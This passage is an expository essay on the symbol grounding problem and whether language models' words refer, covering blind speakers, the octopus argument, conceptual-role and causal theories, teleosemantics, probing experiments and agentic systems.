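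All of these tests showed people actions or hands rather than words, so they support only an indirect conclusion about the word "clap". Someone born without hands can't learn the word by clapping, but they can still learn it through perception, by seeing and hearing other people clap.

### What a blind speaker means by "red"

A person born blind can know that nothing is red and green all over, that red is more like orange than like blue, and that stop signs are red so that drivers will notice them. Such a person can reason with "red" but can't apply it by sight, which is the reverse of Brandom's parrot.

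Their word still has application conditions in the normative sense. If a blind man says his green shirt is red, he is wrong, and a sighted friend or a talking colour detector can tell him so. A causal theory of reference can explain why. As with "Gödel", he got the word from other people, who use it for red things, so he doesn't have to recognise red things himself.

He doesn't know what red looks like, and someone who counts that as part of the word's meaning will say he understands it only partly. But nobody sees ultraviolet light, and physicists understand "ultraviolet". It seems better to say that he knows what "red" means but lacks an experience that most speakers have had.

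Blind speakers can also perceive many other things. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, a preregistered 2025 study, asked blind and sighted people to express words through silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but just as often for things they could pick up. A blind child can learn the words of a grounding set through touch, hearing, taste and smell, and parents can tell the child which things are red.

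The evidence shows that people can understand a particular word without the sense or movement it seems to depend on. It doesn't follow that they could understand words without any senses at all, because the remaining senses may make up for the missing one. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, later wrote about colours, but she learned that things have names through touch, when her teacher spelled "water" into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Researchers can't test a person who has never had any senses, because no one could teach that person a word.

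## Do the words of language models refer to anything?

In a footnote to his dictionary example, Harnad said that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language even from all of Chinese literature. A *text-only model*, a language model trained on writing without images, sound or action, is very close to the learner he had in mind. Such models write fluent Chinese, so they have clearly learned something, but people dispute whether their words refer to anything.

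Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains how they learn. A program first divides text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The model estimates how probable a text is by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

After "the cat sat on the", a language model should give "mat" a high probability of being the next token. Training repeatedly compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more likely. Inside the model, each token becomes a *vector*, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space with many dimensions. Words that occur in similar contexts get nearby vectors. A word's vector also depends on the text around it, so "play" gets different vectors in "the children play" and "theatrical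 play". To write, the model picks a next token using its probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

No step in this procedure involves an actual cat. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language-processing researchers in 2022, and about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough data and computing power.

### The octopus on the cable

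The best-known argument against the view that language models' words refer to anything is in *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth, its *form*. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a *communicative intent* that someone can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out the intent. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn the relation.

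They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything on the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus handles small talk well. One day A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus doesn't know what ropes or coconuts are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to after similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks she has. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus can't give her a useful answer.

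The argument depends on how much a text reveals about the intents behind it. Bender and Koller think that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub couldn't run a program, because the code doesn't come with its results. But some of that code consists of unit tests, which state what a program should produce from a given input. They accept that a learner could get the meaning of Java from these tests if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. Ordinary writing contains something similar, as when a reader comments under a recipe that the cake collapsed. So text can report what happened when somebody acted on other text, and it isn't obvious that a model must be specially equipped to learn from such reports.

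They also point out that children don't learn language from form alone. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and infants learning English could learn from a visitor, but not from a screen, to distinguish Mandarin sounds. This is good evidence that children need other people, but weaker evidence that a learner needs to perceive what words are about, since television viewers can see things as well as hear them named.

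### Predictions that failed

The octopus story combines a claim about meaning with a prediction that the replies of a system trained only on form will eventually show that it doesn't understand. At the time, the prediction seemed likely to hold. When Bender and Koller told GPT-2, a 2019 model, about the bear and the sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" In a longer version of the test, it suggested punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also asked it to continue "Three plus five equals". Four of its five attempts gave a number: seven, six, ten and five. They argued that no pure language model could do the sum.

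GPT-3 showed that this was wrong within the year. OpenAI trained it only to predict text, and in 2020 it added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy after seeing some worked examples. *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes that models now often give plausible answers to questions like how to build a coconut catapult. They can also work out what many short programs will do. These later successes are less clean tests of the claim, because chatbots are also trained on people's ratings of their answers, and Bender and Koller exempted systems trained on more than form.

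These successes don't bear on another of their examples. They imagine a model that gets English text and a large collection of unlabelled photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and say it couldn't count the jumping dogs in a picture. Some models now answer questions about pictures, but they can learn this from pictures paired with captions, which supply the connection the example leaves out.

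Another prediction shows how hard the claim about meaning is to test. Some translation programs learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translations. Bender and Koller said that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that the right lesson might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, and a sceptic can say the same about any task a program does well.

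Good performance doesn't establish reference either. Suppose people on Earth and Twin Earth had each trained a model in 1750. Their texts would have been identical, so identical training would have produced identical models that gave the same answers. But if the models' words referred to anything, "water" would have referred to H₂O in the Earth model and XYZ in the Twin Earth model. No test of their answers could have revealed this difference. A sceptic whose predictions about performance all prove wrong can therefore still hold that the words refer to nothing, but can no longer cite the models' mistakes as evidence.

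### Is meaning mostly role?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply that the octopus argument assumes that meaning requires reference. We understand "aphid-sized accordion" and "perpetual motion machine", though neither refers to anything. We can even infer that the King of San Francisco, if there were one, would probably live in one of the nicer parts of town. They think a word's meaning is mostly its *conceptual role*, its relations to other concepts, and that reference is one optional part. Conceptual role is close to what earlier sections called inferential role.

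Piantadosi and Hill's main example is "postage stamp". Stamps could be made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. Ants might use stamps made of scent. Roughly, something counts as a stamp if you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Nobody has considered all the possible stamps, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference can't determine the concept. Their conclusion is right if "reference" means a list of stamps in someone's head. But a word can refer to things nobody has thought of, as "cup" refers to cups nobody has made yet, so the example doesn't separate meaning from reference as sharply as they suggest.

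Their argument that text can teach conceptual roles is more persuasive. People's concepts helped to produce the text, and a learner can often work back from an effect to its cause. Scientists can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. A more recent example is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has never been shown a zinc ion, but it often arranges a protein's parts correctly around the place where one belongs. Astronomers similarly worked out where Neptune was from the motion of Uranus.

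If this is right, the octopus could learn that coconuts grow on trees, that they are hard, and that you can throw them. It would know much of the role of "coconut" but not what a coconut looks like. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with people who didn't know that water was H₂O and so couldn't identify it by its composition.

Their account has more trouble with reference. They say that the right relationships among concepts let you determine what a word refers to, but Putnam's permutations change what all the symbols refer to while keeping every relationship among them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* similarly objects that indefinitely many networks of representations are coherent, and something has to pick out the one that fits our world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) observes that even inferentialism, the view that meaning is inferential role, needs some interaction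 with the world, such as someone pointing and saying "this is a cat".

Piantadosi and Hill also say that people revised the reference of "water" when they discovered its composition. On Putnam's view, "water" had referred to the same stuff all along, and people discovered what it was made of. If Putnam is right, reference isn't just another part of the network of concepts, because the network changed while the reference stayed the same.

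### Luke, Peano and the ants

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2023) uses an example to examine reference. Suppose ants crossing the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke texts you the same words. Luke has only just heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, from a one-line article that made this claim. Gödel actually proved the theorem, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing.

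As in Kripke's Gödel story, Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of someone else. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. People also defer to experts about what words mean, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false if they call an elm a beech.

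Now suppose a language model reads the same article and produces the same sentence. Its input wasn't just a string of shapes, because the word "Peano" in the article already had a history that led back to the man. Luke didn't need to know that history for his word to refer, so the model's ignorance of it shouldn't matter. What matters, they argue, is whether the model belongs to a community that uses the name. They don't claim to settle this, but they answer two reasons for thinking that it doesn't:

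- A member of the community may have to draw suitable inferences, such as that an elm is a tree. But links between words are what language models are best at learning.
- A speaker may have to *intend* to use the name as others do. If that requires explicit thoughts about reference, then young children don't refer. If an implicit intention is enough, it is an open question whether models have one.

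They end with the example of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a text screen controlled by his brainwaves. If he learned to write "Get me out of here!" and the sentence about Peano, most people would say that he had joined our community and was referring to Peano. The example is a vivid answer to the view that reference always requires perception. But Izzy is a person who wants to get out, and that may be why we readily count him as a speaker.

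The argument explains some ordinary failures well. If a chatbot says that Peano proved Gödel's theorem, it makes a false statement about a real man. If it invents a mathematician and credits him with a theorem, no history connects the name to anyone, so, like "Vulcan", it refers to nothing.

It also makes reference very easy to achieve. A photocopy of Luke's message contains a word that refers to Peano, but the photocopier doesn't refer to him. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's *words* refer, and leave aside whether the model refers to anything by using them. Unlike a photocopier, a model writes sentences that nobody has written before. But if its words get their reference only from our use of them, a sceptic can accept the whole argument and still say that their meaning is derived.

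Cases in which a model introduces a new name are harder for that sceptic. Suppose you describe a stray cat to a chatbot, which suggests calling it Biscuit and adds that Biscuit should see a vet. Nobody has used "Biscuit" for your cat before. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*. The chatbot uses the name in a new sentence before you reply, which counts against the view that "Biscuit" refers to the cat only because you accept the name. And if a friend had sent the same message, we would say that the friend had named the cat.

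### What the model was trained to do

Even if a model inherits its words from us, it might have states with meanings of their own. *The Vector Grounding Problem* looks for these in the model's internal vectors, and begins by separating five relations that people call "grounding":

| Kind of grounding | What the representation of "dog" connects to |
|---|---|
| Referential | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | stored sights, sounds and movements involving dogs |
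| Relational | other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | what the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | a store of information about dogs |

Only referential grounding connects a representation directly with something in the world. The other kinds connect it with more representations, so we would still need to know what those are about. This applies to stored images too, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's icons don't solve his problem. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only the referential kind is relevant to language models but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

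Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution, which draws on causal theories and teleosemantics, has two conditions. The model's internal states must carry information about the world, and a history of selection or learning must have given them the function of carrying it. The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People write that Paris is the capital of France because it is, so a model that learns from their sentences picks up information about France.

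The second condition is harder. Many people wrongly believe that goldfish forget everything within three seconds. Training on prediction rewards a model for predicting whatever people write about goldfish, including this mistake. So prediction alone might give the model's states the function of tracking what people say about goldfish rather than what is true of them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore emphasize *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a later stage of training. People compare the model's answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the ones they preferred. If people prefer true answers about goldfish, the model's internal states that survive training may do so because they carry information about goldfish.

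Schüle thinks this stage is less important because it mainly controls a model's output without much changing its internal representations. He points out that earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. But a function can depend on history even when the mechanism stays the same. The vending machine in Panama got a new function without any new parts. Feedback could likewise give a model's existing states a new function by being the reason they were kept.

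A better objection is that raters reward what *seems* true to them. If they believe the story about goldfish, they will reward the false answer. We could then say either that the model's function is to track the facts and it sometimes fails, or that its function is to track its raters' opinions and it succeeds. This is the same dispute as the one about the frog and the black dot, which teleosemantics hasn't resolved. The problem is smaller for the programming and mathematical problems on which companies now also train models, because a computer can check those answers without relying on anyone's opinion.

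Meaning that a language model acquires from raters need not be derived just because the raters have purposes of their own. Raters reward answers and don't assign meanings to the model's vectors, which they never see. Breeders also selected bloodhounds for their own purposes, yet a bloodhound's sense of smell seems to give the bloodhound itself information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that images and movement aren't what matters. Millions of people get an implant at birth, called a *sensorigraph*, that records everything they sense and do. A network then learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. Its sensory data is very rich, but all of it comes from other people's contact with the world, as a language model's text does. They grant that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but treat this as a difference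 of degree. The example shows that training on sensory recordings isn't the same as perceiving, but leaves open whether a camera in use would add something.

### Solving the problem or getting round it

Luciano Floridi and Taddeo set a strict condition for any solution to the symbol grounding problem, but Floridi now argues that language models don't need to meet it. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argue that models *circumvent* the problem by using content that people have already grounded.

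They compare two routes from a question to an answer. A person in some situation h, with certain knowledge and goals, can consult what others have written and interpret it. This leads to a set of propositions, P_human(h). Alternatively, the person can prompt a model and interpret its output, which leads to another set, P_AI(h). The model's answer is *sound* if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

meaning that everything in it is also something an ideally well-informed person could have got from reliable sources. If it contains anything else, it is a *hallucination*.

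Different situations can lead to the same prompt. Two people might ask how hot Paris gets in July, one planning a trip to France and the other to Paris, Texas. To be safe whoever is asking, a model should assert only what belongs to the human set for every situation that could have produced the prompt c′:

⋂ { P_human(h) : h leads to c′ }

Both travellers' sets include the fact that July is hotter than January, but only one includes a typical July temperature for the French city. In practice, the model could ask which Paris they mean.

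On this definition, whether an answer is a hallucination depends on the sources and not directly on the facts. If the best available sources were eighteenth-century textbooks, the answer "burning things give off phlogiston" would be sound, while a lucky guess that burning things combine with oxygen would be a hallucination. Floridi and colleagues accept that sound answers can be false and that hallucinations can be true.

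The diagram of the two routes also has an arrow for experience, from people directly to the world, and the model has no such arrow. They base their claim that a model's apparent grasp of meaning derives from ours on this difference. The difference fairly describes where the model's information comes from, but the human route to an answer in their diagram doesn't use the experience arrow either. It goes through written content, like Luke's route to Peano. They also add a step that assigns meaning to the model's output and define it as the user's interpretation, so they assume from the start that the output needs interpreting. We have to interpret a friend's messages too, and we don't infer that the friend's words had no meaning until we did.

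Mandelkern and Linzen could accept nearly everything in this account of where models get their information. They would say the circumvention works *because* words keep their reference as they pass through the model. The remaining dispute, which the mathematics doesn't address, is whether reference that comes entirely from other speakers is the model's own.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, takes a position between the two. He thinks models may have a form of reference, but a derivative one that they get only through language. He also thinks the debate has treated reference too much like a hook that joins one word to one thing. In practice, we judge whether someone is referring to Paris by a pattern of abilities, such as telling the French city from the one in Texas, accepting corrections, and keeping to the topic. He calls this pattern a *referential profile*. People build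 these profiles partly from perception and memory, whereas a model gets only the traces that people's profiles have left in text, which training turns into relations among vectors.

Rhee's addition is useful because a causal chain alone doesn't explain how a model keeps the two cities apart. As evidence that models contain such profiles, he cites research that finds internal features corresponding to particular things. In 2024, for example, Anthropic found a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the feature enough, the model generated statements that it was the bridge.

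That experiment shows that the feature influences what the model says, and the feature's response to pictures shows that it doesn't depend on one string of letters. But a profile, like a conceptual role, is a pattern of use. A feature for an exact copy of the bridge on Twin Earth could have the same profile, so we would still need the causal history to explain why this feature is about the bridge in San Francisco.

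### What the experiments measure

Most experiments on this subject compare a model's internal structure with the structure of something else. Colours suit such comparisons because each has definite relations to the others, as red is closer to orange than to green. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the vectors text-only models gave to colour words were arranged somewhat like the colours in a standard map of how people see colour. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then gave GPT-3 some colour names with the codes that computer screens use for them, such as [255, 0, 0] for red, and found that it did well when asked for the codes of other colours.

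They also tested directions, using small grids made of text characters. After seeing a few labelled directions, GPT-3 could label others, even when the researchers had rotated the whole grid. The rotated grids are especially informative because a model that can adjust when "north" points to the right has learned how directions relate to one another, and is using the examples to work out which word goes with which direction. Similarly, a robot that has a map of its house as a row of rooms needs to identify only one end. These results show *matching structure* but not reference, because the examples in the prompt connected the structure to those particular colours and grids.

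Researchers often look for structure with a *probe*, a small program trained to read some property off a model's vectors. Probes have recovered the coordinates of cities from text-only models more accurately than chance, and were more accurate with larger models. This shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello without telling it the rules or that there was a board. A probe could then read the state of each square from the model's vectors with an error rate of 1.7%, against 26.2% for an untrained model. When the researchers changed the vectors to represent a different position, the model predicted moves that were legal in the new position, so it was using its internal representation of the board. But the games in this version of the experiment came from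 a program that picked legal moves at random, so although the model's representation had the right structure, there was no physical board for it to refer to.

The largest comparison of models' and people's judgments about words gave less flattering results. Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) published it as *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They took about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two large surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. The ratings fell into three groups:

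1. *Non-sensorimotor* features, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word is.
2. *Sensory* features, meaning how much people experience the thing through each of six senses, one of which is sensation inside the body.
3. *Motor* features, meaning how much people use each of five parts of the body, such as the hands or the legs, in dealing with it.

The researchers asked models from OpenAI and Google to rate the same words and compared the results with people's ratings. The ratings matched most closely on the non-sensorimotor features, less closely on the sensory ones, and least closely on the motor ones. Models trained on images as well as text matched people's ratings of vision-related features more closely than text-only models did.

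This fits the idea that text leaves out much of what people learn through their bodies. The comparison between models trained with and without images is less certain, because the companies' newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. But general improvement wouldn't by itself explain a gain linked to vision.

A text-only model's word "rose" could still refer to roses even though the model does worse on how roses smell. The blind adults who thought that hippos have fur were wrong about hippos, which was possible only because their word referred to hippos. Xu's result is therefore evidence of a partial mismatch in structure, but it doesn't show whether the model's words refer.

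Another 2025 comparison found a closer match. Changde Du and colleagues asked two models which of three objects was the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million judgments on 1,854 objects. One model got only the objects' names, and the other got pictures. Both models' judgments fitted a set of 66 dimensions, many of which people could easily interpret, such as whether something is an animal or a food. Again, the match is in structure. Deciding that a teapot goes with a cup rather than a horse depends mostly on categories, and people write about those far more than about how much they use their torso to deal with a teapot. This may explain why Du's models did better than Xu's.

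A third study from that year, *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked inside a model for the link between words and surroundings. Shuyu Wu and colleagues used transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes on what is going on. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for when it described the scene and one for when somebody said it, so the model started out with no connection between "book" in the notes and "book" in speech.

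After training, the model predicted the spoken word "book" more easily when there was a book in the scene. The researchers traced this to the middle layers of the network, where certain components gather information about the scene and pass it on to the prediction. They found the same effect in models that received images and in a different type of modern network, but not in an older type.

In the version without images, the scene is a set of tokens that a person wrote, so the experiment shows how a model connects one set of tokens with another, which is relational grounding by the classification above. In the version with images, the same mechanism connects words with images that real objects helped to cause, which meets one requirement of a causal theory of reference. But this connection doesn't determine whether the word is about the book or about book-like images, so it doesn't show reference.

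An experiment could more easily support the claim that a model's words refer if we first agreed on a theory of reference. On Kripke's view, the relevant evidence is the history of the training text, and measuring the model's vectors could not replace it. On a teleosemantic view, we would need to know why training kept a particular state of the model. Researchers could study that by changing what training rewards and observing whether the state persists.

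### Models with images and tools

The octopus argument and the sceptical part of the Luke argument concern systems that receive only text. The leading models of 2026 also take images and act through software, so these arguments apply to only part of what they do. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that since they first circulated their paper in 2023, models have become more multimodal and more often form part of systems that use tools.

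van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe such a system as a model plus a *harness*, a program that runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which decides what to do next. They even use "LLM", short for "large language model", for systems that process images and tool commands.

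Suppose such a system writes a command to delete a file called draft.txt, and the command deletes that file. As with Sloman's memory addresses, what the computer does connects the name to the file, regardless of what a user takes the name to mean. The system can also be wrong about the file. It might report that the file is empty, then open it, find three pages of text, and correct itself.

A camera can do something similar for "cup", and the system has learned from text how its many other words are related to these. Like Sloman's tethers, a few such links may help to fix the meanings of the rest. But they can't connect a model to everything its words are about. Peano died in 1932, so no camera or command can connect a model to him now. The model's use of his name, like Luke's, is connected to him only by the chain that runs through other people's words.
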